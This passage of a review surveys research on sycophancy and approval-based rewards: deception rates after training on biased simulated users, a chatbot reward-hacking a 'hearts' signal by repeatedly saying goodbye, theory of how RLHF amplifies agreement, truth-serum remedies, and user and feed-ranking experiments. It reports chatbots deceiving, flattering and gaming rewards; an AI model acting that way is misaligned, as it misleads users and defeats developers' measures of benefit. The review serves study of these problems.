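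The trained models were then tested on DeceptionBench, which compares a model's answers with what it appears to believe when it isn't under pressure. The original model gave deceptive answers 26.9% of the time.

| Share of biased users | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

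Hu and colleagues report that deception increases noticeably once 10% of users are biased. But the published percentages fit a test of only about 180 questions, so raising the share of biased users from 0% to 10% adds just five or six deceptive answers, and deception falls slightly at 20%. The rise at 50% and 100% under supervised fine-tuning is more convincing.

On a second benchmark, MASK, they report an effect with only 5% biased users. The honesty score for questions about facts fell from 47.8 to 44.9 with supervised fine-tuning and from 48.0 to 41.4 with KTO. These thresholds come from one small model and one way of simulating users, so a company shouldn't treat 5% or 10% as a safe limit, especially since Williams and colleagues found targeted harm at 2%.

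### Real users and a mixed reward

Both experiments used simulated users because, as Williams and colleagues point out, repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real people would be expensive and ethically difficult. They argue that their result matters if even a small minority of real users behaves like the simulated one. This argument is plausible, but the simulation can't show how large that minority is or whether a chatbot could recognise those users among millions of ordinary conversations.

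The training also pushed harder towards approval than many companies would. In most of the runs, approval was the only reward, and the researchers tested the version that earned the most approval. Han and colleagues instead trained a much larger, 70-billion-parameter model on separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. They made three versions, with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. They randomly assigned real users to one of these versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

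| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on experts' judgements, not from the users in the live test. At a weight of 0.1, the increase in hearts is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

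The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends, and the version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when it should have kept helping. This is *reward hacking*: a model earns reward through a side effect of the scoring rule without doing what its designers want.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to stay. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. The live test didn't measure whether users got better advice, and a harmful pattern affecting 2% of users could have gone unnoticed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a pleasant answer and a useful one can easily differ.

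*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes similar problems with a chatbot in production. Users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the reward model favoured long answers over useful questions. They also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. The developers concluded that predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting were unsuitable as direct rewards, and used them only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers for training.

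### When training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when optimising a reward increases a model's agreement with false beliefs. RLHF, or *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, is the usual name for training a model on human preferences.

Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ before this training, $r(y)$ the answer's reward and $\beta$ how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If training works perfectly, the new probability is

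$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^{\beta r(y)}$ over the original model's answers. If the original model agrees with probability $p$, the change in that probability is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1-m_0)$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r(y)}$ among agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the average among correcting ones. Agreement grows exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. Because the exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, this happens when agreeing answers are over-represented among the most highly rewarded answers.

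Suppose the original model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time. In case A, every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1 and every correction gets 0. In case B, every correction gets 1, the most charming fifth of the agreeing answers get 3, and the rest of the agreeing answers get 0.

| Strength of training $\beta$ | Agreement, case A | Agreement, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 19% |
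| 1 | 40% | 31% |
| 2 | 65% | 73% |

In case B, strong training raises agreement to 73%, even though agreeing answers earn 0.6 on average and corrections earn 1. Light training reduces agreement slightly, but stronger training increasingly selects the charming answers. A developer who compared only the average rewards, or tested only a lightly trained version, would wrongly conclude that the reward favours honesty.

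The rewards usually come from people comparing pairs of answers. If raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the user in 60% of comparisons, a standard reward model gives agreement an advantage of $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. But if one correction in ten is so good that raters choose it 99% of the time, the average advantage of agreement becomes $0.9\times0.41-0.1\times4.60\approx-0.09$. Light training may therefore not increase agreement, even though raters still prefer it in most comparisons.

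Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistaken belief higher than correction. They took factual questions from an existing test set, SycophancyEval, with a mistaken belief added to each prompt, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The direction of the change matched the theory, although the theorem assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation.

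They also conjecture, but have not tested, that people favour agreement more when rating answers to their own questions, because they may believe the mistake in the question. If so, thumbs-up buttons would be a riskier source of reward than independent raters, because the person who presses the button also wrote the prompt.

### Where agreement enters training

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, but few had compared it with earlier training stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, November 2026) compared the stages in three families of open models whose developers had released versions from each one. A model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and then preference training.

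Three tests measure the model's sycophancy before and after preference training, and the table gives the scores. The first test measures how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the second how often it adopts the user's opinions, and the third how much it validates people who ask for personal advice.

| Model | Abandons correct answers | Adopts opinions | Validates in advice |
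|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4 → 48.0 | 91.8 → 91.8 | 76.6 → 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5 → 63.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 83.9 → 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9 → 45.1 | 84.8 → 92.0 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Every model already had at least 92% of its later score before preference training began. The largest increase after fine-tuning, 11.7 points in OLMo's tendency to adopt opinions, came from a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

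These results are compatible with the amplification theorem, under which preference training can reduce agreement when the reward favours correction. The factor $p(1-p)$ also limits the change when a model already agrees nearly all the time. This factor is 0.25 at 50% agreement and about 0.07 at 92%.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Fine-tuning and preference examples activated it about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. These counts are weaker evidence than the test scores because they don't show how much each example changes a model. In all three model families, the preferred answers activated the pattern more than the rejected ones, so the preference data did lean towards sycophancy.

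The results support a narrower version of the standard account. Preference training can amplify agreement, but these models showed most of it before that training. Much of their fine-tuning data came from larger models that had been through preference training themselves, so some of the earlier agreement may still be an indirect effect of preference training. The study also covers only small models, none of which learned from live thumbs-up ratings, so it doesn't contradict Williams and colleagues, who rewarded approval directly and repeatedly.

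Human preference data also tend to favour validating answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how often people preferred the more validating of two answers with how often they preferred the less validating one. The more validating answer was preferred more often, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, though much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. The difference depends on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge. For false or unsupportable moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators across five countries to study diverse values, it was −2.3, meaning the less validating answer was preferred slightly more often.

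An automated judge can also introduce the bias. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge instructed to value qualities such as supportiveness or social harmony. Inappropriate agreement was 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite qualities and 37.9% when they were neutral. The researchers had selected 20 values likely to have this effect. With randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

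Some sycophancy may reflect a general tendency to give unsupported claims too much weight, rather than a desire for approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models adopted false claims from experts and reference works even more readily than from users. A user's false claim also had about as much influence when the models were told that only a private grader would see the answer. This doesn't settle where the habit came from, because models could have learned it through approval and kept it without an audience. Still, the findings suggest that removing approval from the reward may not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

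### Training remedies

The amplification theorem suggests subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that endorse a false belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that the smallest penalty that keeps agreement at its original level is

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

At $\beta=2$, this is 1 in case A above and 1.2 in case B. They did not train a model with it. A developer would also need software that reliably detects agreement with false beliefs, and training could teach the model to exploit the software's mistakes.

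Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tested a reward that needs neither users' approval nor correct answers. It uses *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring rule that Prelec proposed in 2004 for drawing honest answers from people when nobody can check them. The model answers the same true-or-false question 64 times, after reading a user's opinion about it. Each time, it also predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". An answer earns

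$$\ln\frac{\text{share of the group that gave it}}{\text{share the group predicted}}$$

plus a score for how closely its own prediction matched the group's answers. If 40% answer "true" when every prediction was 30%, a "true" answer earns $\ln(0.4/0.3)\approx0.29$ for being surprisingly common, and a "false" answer earns $\ln(0.6/0.7)\approx-0.15$.

Copying the user no longer brings extra reward once the predictions account for it, because copied answers are then no longer more common than predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and in a large enough group, honest answers receive more reward on average. An honest answer here is one that matches what the model believes, which may be wrong. They don't prove that training will make the model honest.

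For SmolLM3-3B, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy otherwise fell by two points. Without the score for predictions, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything, which also prevents changes but is useless. Rewarding the predictions alone reduced sycophancy too, which the theory doesn't explain.

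The method had little effect on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in the same test of 100 questions. All five models held their positions longer in conversations with repeated pushback, but the improvement was statistically significant for only three. Fine-tuning SmolLM3 on artificial examples with known correct answers reduced the share of answers it changed to 1%, using about one-eightieth as much computation as the truth serum. The truth serum is therefore mainly attractive when correct answers are scarce. It also replaced approval as the reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could restrain a chatbot that is still rewarded for thumbs-up ratings.

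A remedy for sycophancy can also make a model less likely to accept valid corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a source described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%, and half of the suggestions in that test were correct. Instructions against sycophancy also made models accept good information less often. Mytsyk and colleagues compared answers with and without a user's unsupported opinion, so their comparison can't show whether their trained model would still accept a well-supported correction.

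## Studies of users: do clicks, ratings and return visits track benefit?

In most of the training experiments, researchers decided in advance which answers would harm a simulated user and whether she would approve of them anyway. To learn how often real users' approval doesn't match what benefits them, researchers have to record what people click, rate or return to, and separately measure how they fare. Few studies do both. The closest ones take a feed away from people and ask how they feel, let people restrict their own use, or compare the effects of a flattering chatbot and a more critical one.

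### Paying people to leave

If time spent on a feed measured its benefit to users, people who stopped using it should feel worse. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) tested this before the 2020 US presidential election in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to deactivate their accounts for $25 a week. They paid a randomly chosen 27% to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. Participants then reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

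On an index of the three answers, people who stayed off Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than those who stayed off for one, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. The gain for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the other outcomes they tested. For comparison, they cite a meta-analysis in which the average psychological intervention improved emotional state by 0.27. Exploratory analyses suggest that the Facebook gain came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram gain from women under 25.

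The time these people spent on the two platforms was therefore not a sign that the platforms made them feel better. The harm was small on average, and it depends on what people did instead. Tracking software on participants' phones showed that other apps took up most of the time freed from Facebook and all of the time freed from Instagram, so the trial mostly compares one app with another. An earlier Facebook trial by Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), about a twentieth the size, did not make this shift to other apps clear because it relied on people's own accounts of their time.

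In *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?* (Walsh, Regan and colleagues, 2024), people who restricted digital media reported higher life satisfaction and self-esteem, and less loneliness and stress, than a control group. People who restricted only social media became more mindful but also reported more negative emotion. Switching to other apps may explain part of the difference, since the first group had fewer left to switch to.

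Pooled results from smaller trials suggest a larger benefit from quitting or cutting back. *The effects of social media restriction*, a meta-analysis of 32 articles covering 5,544 people, puts the average gain in well-being at 0.17 standard deviations, nearly three times the Facebook estimate. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, another meta-analysis of randomised trials, reports the benefit in its title. But the 32 articles average only about 170 people each. A simple comparison of two groups of 85 has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the true effect is about 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.06 with the same reliability takes about 4,400 people in each group. If journals prefer significant results, small trials that happened to find large effects will be over-represented.

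Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, argues that even a flawless trial of this kind can't settle what social media has done to teenagers. The trials measure the effect of quitting for a few weeks, while the public argument is about joining and staying for years. A girl who has spent two years learning to compare herself with influencers may keep doing so during a three-week break. The trial also removes her, but not her friends, from the platform, so she may lose touch with them and still be affected by what they see there.

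The last point also applies to feeds. When a company changes what its feed rewards, it usually does so for everybody, and some of the effects will reach people through their friends. Felton recommends assigning whole groups to a treatment to capture these effects. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe* describes a planned experiment with more than 8,000 people in 23 countries. The experiment should show how much the effect of reducing social media use varies between countries, though the reduction lasts only two weeks.

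### Minutes people would rather not spend

Mood is an imprecise measure of welfare, because someone can be glad of an hour that didn't improve her mood. Another approach is to compare how much people use an app with how much they had planned to. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the difference is due to the user's impulsive self.

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set a daily limit for each of their other apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people had to choose their limits in advance, and in most cases they couldn't override a limit on the spot.

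Nobody was paid to set a limit, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group's use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. They also said their screen time was closer to their ideal.

Allcott and colleagues separately offered some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the offer lasted. Using the apps less had evidently weakened the habit, because after the offer ended these people still used them for 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the first three weeks and 12 minutes less in the next three.

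The researchers combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The limits removed 22 of those minutes directly. The other 26 come from the model's account of habit, in which every unplanned minute today makes people want a little more tomorrow. More than half of the estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how demand and habits work. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried produced a higher estimate. The participants were volunteers, studied in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic. *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, gives a figure of about one-third, based on the same experiment.

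By this estimate, roughly two-thirds of watch time is time people would have chosen to spend, so watch time carries information about what they want. But an average share is weak evidence about the next minute the system adds. If people already watch most of what they planned to watch, the extra minutes may be mainly impulsive.

The lasting effect of the payments also makes it harder to treat return visits as evidence of welfare. Agarwal and colleagues' method counts a slowly fading urge to return as benefit, but habits built partly on unwanted use also seem to take weeks to fade. The lasting effect is direct evidence that using a feed changes how much people later want to use it, which the simulations of changing preferences had to assume.

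Mood surveys would have missed much of the improvement. People in the paid group scored higher on an index of well-being, mostly because they could concentrate better and were less distracted. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change by a statistically significant amount.

Monetary valuations are no clearer a signal of benefit. People would pay far less to use social media platforms than they would demand to give them up, and a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026) argues that both sums are poor guides to well-being. It suggests that some users think they are wasting their time, which would help explain the low sums they would pay. Users may demand so much to leave partly because they would be excluded if everyone else stayed, a trap described in research that Felton cites. In the deactivation trial, users wanted payment to leave Facebook but felt slightly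 better without it.

### A chatbot that takes your side

For chatbots, the relevant signals are ratings and the wish to return. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues found that, for general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the models' rate was "48% higher". The paper's charts show this as a difference from the human rate, which would mean the models endorsed about 87% of actions. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute, all from writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. They also endorsed 47%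 of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now several generations old.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or disagreed with them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

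| Participant's answer | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would come back for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the flattering version higher and were more eager to return to it, but it made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. In their messages to the other person, 75% of those who received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received the flattering one. A developer choosing between the two versions by ratings or intended return visits would pick the flattering one.

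In the third experiment, where people discussed their own conflicts, the effect on willingness to repair was about a third of its size in the first. These people knew the other person and had presumably thought about the quarrel before. This experiment is the better guide to ordinary use, and it suggests that one conversation has a modest effect, reducing willingness to repair by about 10%. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, partly so that people's views could shift. People who are certain they were wronged might be harder to sway.

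The experiments don't clearly show harm, for two reasons. First, they compare a chatbot that validates with one that disapproves, and have no neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. They can't show whether the validating chatbot left people worse off than no chatbot. Second, nobody established who was at fault in the disputes discussed in the live chats. Some participants had probably been treated badly, and for them a reduced wish to apologise could be an improvement. The case for harm is stronger in the imagined disputes, where outsiders had judged the participant's side to be in the wrong.

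The second experiment also tested whether scepticism protects people from flattery, by telling some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted the writer less and rated the reply lower, but the flattery changed their judgement just as much. Participants often called the sycophantic replies objective, fair or honest, and developers can't learn about a bias from ratings if the people giving them don't notice it.

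### Students who didn't notice

Programming tasks, unlike quarrels, have correct answers against which users' work can be checked. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who were new to machine learning to repair two programs, each containing four planted mistakes. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that went along with their misconceptions, and on the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them. Before each task, the students wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program. They had 10 to 15 minutes to fix it.

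With the correcting chatbot, students closed 49% of the performance gap between the broken program and a fully repaired one. With the agreeable chatbot, they closed 5%, which was indistinguishable from no progress. Results varied widely between students, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. With the agreeable chatbot, students spent much of their time pursuing wrong ideas it had endorsed.

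Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said in interviews that they had noticed no difference. They could see their program's test scores as they worked, but each student used the two chatbots on different tasks. A student who made no progress on the second program could reasonably conclude that it was harder or that she lacked the skill to write it, and neither conclusion would lower her rating of the chatbot.

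The ratings in this experiment did not reflect a large difference in results, which is a problem for a system that learns from them. Unlike the ratings in the quarrels, however, they did not favour flattery. With only 24 students, the study could easily have missed a small preference for the better chatbot. A company with millions of ratings could detect such a preference if there was one. The setup also widened the gap in results, because another model, which had been given the solutions, identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbot. An ordinary chatbot would sometimes be wrong about the program itself, even if it was willing to disagree with the student.

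The effect on learning was less clear. Students' confidence in true statements about the task was about 22 points lower (on a scale from −100 to 100) after using the agreeable chatbot than after using the other one, but the number of statements they got right did not differ significantly.

### How often it happens in real conversations

Researchers design experiments around situations in which flattery can do damage, so the results don't show how common those situations are. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzes one million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of those, the user asked what to do in their own life, for example whether to take a job or how to handle a partner.

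An automated grader classified Claude as sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 38% in conversations about spirituality and 25% in those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of requests for guidance, but by these figures they account for about a third of the sycophantic conversations.

Anthropic points to pushback as one cause. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user objected to its view and in 9% of the others, and users objected more often when discussing relationships (in 21% of conversations, compared with an average of 15% on other topics). But this can't explain much of the gap, because at those rates six more objections in every 100 conversations would raise sycophancy by only about half a percentage point. It probably matters more that Claude hears only the user's side of the story. In one common pattern, it agreed on that basis that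 the other party was in the wrong.

The 9% and the 51% from the Reddit posts measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that the problem shrank by four-fifths. Cheng and colleagues selected disputes in which the writer was at fault and counted endorsements. Anthropic used unselected conversations, and in most of them the user may have done nothing wrong. Its grader judged responses on criteria such as willingness to push back and praise in proportion to merit. The grader was itself a version of Claude, and staff checked only a small number of its verdicts by hand.

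The logs also cover only the conversation itself, and Anthropic notes that it can't tell from them whether Claude changed anyone's mind, what people did next, or whom they would have asked otherwise. In 22% of the conversations, people mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals. Others said they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. For them the alternative might have been no advice, and even a somewhat flattering answer could be better than none.

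### Which signals to trust, and when

A chatbot's agreement harms users only when they are mistaken. Before their experiment, Bo and colleagues tested the two chatbots on questions that contained no misconception, and their answers did not differ significantly in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues also accept that endorsing someone's plans isn't always harmful. If a woman behaved well in a quarrel and a chatbot tells her so, the answer is both correct and reassuring, and she is right to give it a thumbs-up.

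Ratings are therefore likely to track quality when users know enough to judge an answer or can try it out before they rate it. A programmer, for example, can run the suggested code and see whether it crashes. Ratings track quality least well for novices and for people in the middle of a dispute, because the mistaken belief that makes an answer harmful also makes it look correct. None of these studies compared ratings with later results across a broad sample of everyday conversations, so they don't show how often the two agree overall.

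What a rating measures also depends on when people are asked. Cheng and colleagues' participants gave their ratings within minutes, before any of them had apologised, or refused to, and seen how the other person reacted. A rating given two weeks later could reflect that reaction. But waiting isn't enough by itself, because people also return out of habit after several weeks. In these experiments, the best guide to benefit is the choices people made in advance about their own use. The limits worked for 12 weeks, and they helped most the people who had said at the outset that they wanted to cut down. People's foresight was still imperfect, since participants without limits or payments repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the apps, by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

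The deactivation trial provides another reason not to judge a feed by whether its heaviest users are the happiest. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data and got estimates that were biased in unpredictable directions compared with the experimental ones. Happier people may use an app more or less for reasons unrelated to its effect on them.

Surveying users who were randomly assigned to different versions avoids this bias. About 4,400 answers per version would usually be enough to detect an effect as small as Facebook's, which is a modest number for a service with millions of users. Anthropic proposes a related step for chatbots, which is to interview people about what they did with guidance from Claude.

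## Field experiments: changing what a feed optimises

To learn whether a different reward would serve users better, researchers have to change the ranking of a feed that people use, or at least compare it with another ranking for the same person. A company can do this directly, but outsiders usually have to work with whatever the platform sends to a user's screen.

### Changing a feed from inside and outside

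A platform's own A/B test can include phones, count return visits and cover millions of people. But a test that decides whether to launch a feature typically runs for only one or two weeks, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a review based on a workshop with experts from seven platforms. To measure slower effects, companies keep a *holdout group* of users who don't receive the changes. In *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, Collis describes using a Facebook holdout to study the effects of adverts over nine years.

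Outside researchers can reorder a platform's feed by asking participants to install a browser extension. The extension intercepts each batch of posts the platform sends, a server scores and reorders them, and the browser displays the result. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built an extension for X that lets users move posts up or down according to 78 values. A language model judges how strongly each post expresses those values. A desktop browser extension can't alter the feed in a phone app, and it works mainly with posts the platform has already selected.

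In an audit, researchers collect the platform's ranking and a second ranking for the same user at the same moment, then ask her about posts from both, without changing her feed. This shows what the platform's ranking selects and what she thinks of it, but not how months of exposure would affect her.

None of the three designs measures how creators would respond if the ranking changed for everyone, because creators have little reason to change their posts while most readers still get the old feed.

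### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 American users. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read the tweets in random order. They judged each author's emotions and politics, described how the tweet made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

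The table compares the engagement ranking with the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
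| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The measure of welfare here is what users say they want. Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the engagement algorithm chose to those in the chronological feed, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had found that the engagement ranking increased time spent on the site, so the company could not tell from that measure that users would rather have seen different political tweets.

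The chronological feed favours accounts that post often, so it isn't a neutral baseline. The audit's 2023 preprint lists the accounts that gained and lost most from the engagement ranking. Elon Musk's tweets appeared 1,236 more times than in the chronological feeds, and those of the news agency Reuters 518 fewer times. Some of the extra anger may come from showing fewer plain headlines. But the algorithm had already influenced whom people followed, and had probably led some of those accounts to write angrier tweets. Both effects would make the chronological feed more like the engagement feed, which would make the measured difference too small.

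### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the participants' answers to build a third feed. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want to, and built the feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and more happiness.

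But the new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. How readers felt about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between the two feeds. If users want a feed that insults only their opponents, a ranking that follows their stated preferences will give them one.

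In earlier work on Facebook, Agan and colleagues found the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately as well as by reflex. They also tested a variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

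The new feed was only simulated, so nobody used it. It could choose from only 20 tweets, half of which had been picked for engagement. It also had an advantage that no real feed would have, because the users had already rated every tweet. A platform has to predict most answers from a small sample. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they account for about 4% of the variation. A deployed version would therefore probably perform much worse than the simulated one.

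### Five rankers during an election

The largest browser-extension experiment so far tested whether changing a feed's ranking has lasting effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the presidential election. The sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week and completed at least one survey. Judges chose three of the algorithms that researchers had submitted to a competition, and the organisers added two of their own.

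| Ranker | What it did to the feed |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value |
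| Add News | Inserted reliable news from outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests |

A control group of 2,729 people kept the platforms' own rankings. The main outcome was *affective polarisation*, the extent to which people like their own party's supporters and dislike the other's. Across the five rankers, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 0–100 scale, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points. This gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the narrowing equals about two and a half years of growth.

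An effect this small could be due to chance. The researchers had registered ten outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one result at the 5% level when nothing has changed. The estimates for all five rankers pointed the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they share a control group. Stronger support comes from Piccardi and colleagues, who had found a similar drop of 2.1 points when they moved hostile political posts down on X for ten days. By contrast, experiments that Meta ran with academics around the 2020 election, including one that switched people to a chronological feed, did not change polarisation. The specific change made to a feed therefore probably matters more than simply moving away from engagement ranking.

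Less polarisation may be good for society, but the surveys found no effect on individual users' well-being. They could have missed an effect as small as the one on polarisation. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news and challenges to people's assumptions can be unpleasant, or that these rankers displaced posts people valued. Add News did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news either.

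Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. The rise suggests that X's own ranking did not maximise time on the site. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do more for society without losing engagement. However, one of the rankers, Diverse Approval, significantly reduced time on X. The extension measured only desktop use, so it would have missed any scrolling that people moved to or from their phones.

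### Feeds built from chosen values

A designer can let each user choose a feed's goals instead of choosing one social goal for everyone. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave X users sliders for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. A language model labelled how strongly each post expressed each value. A post's score was the sum of these labels, each multiplied by the weight the user had set for that value, from −1 to 1.

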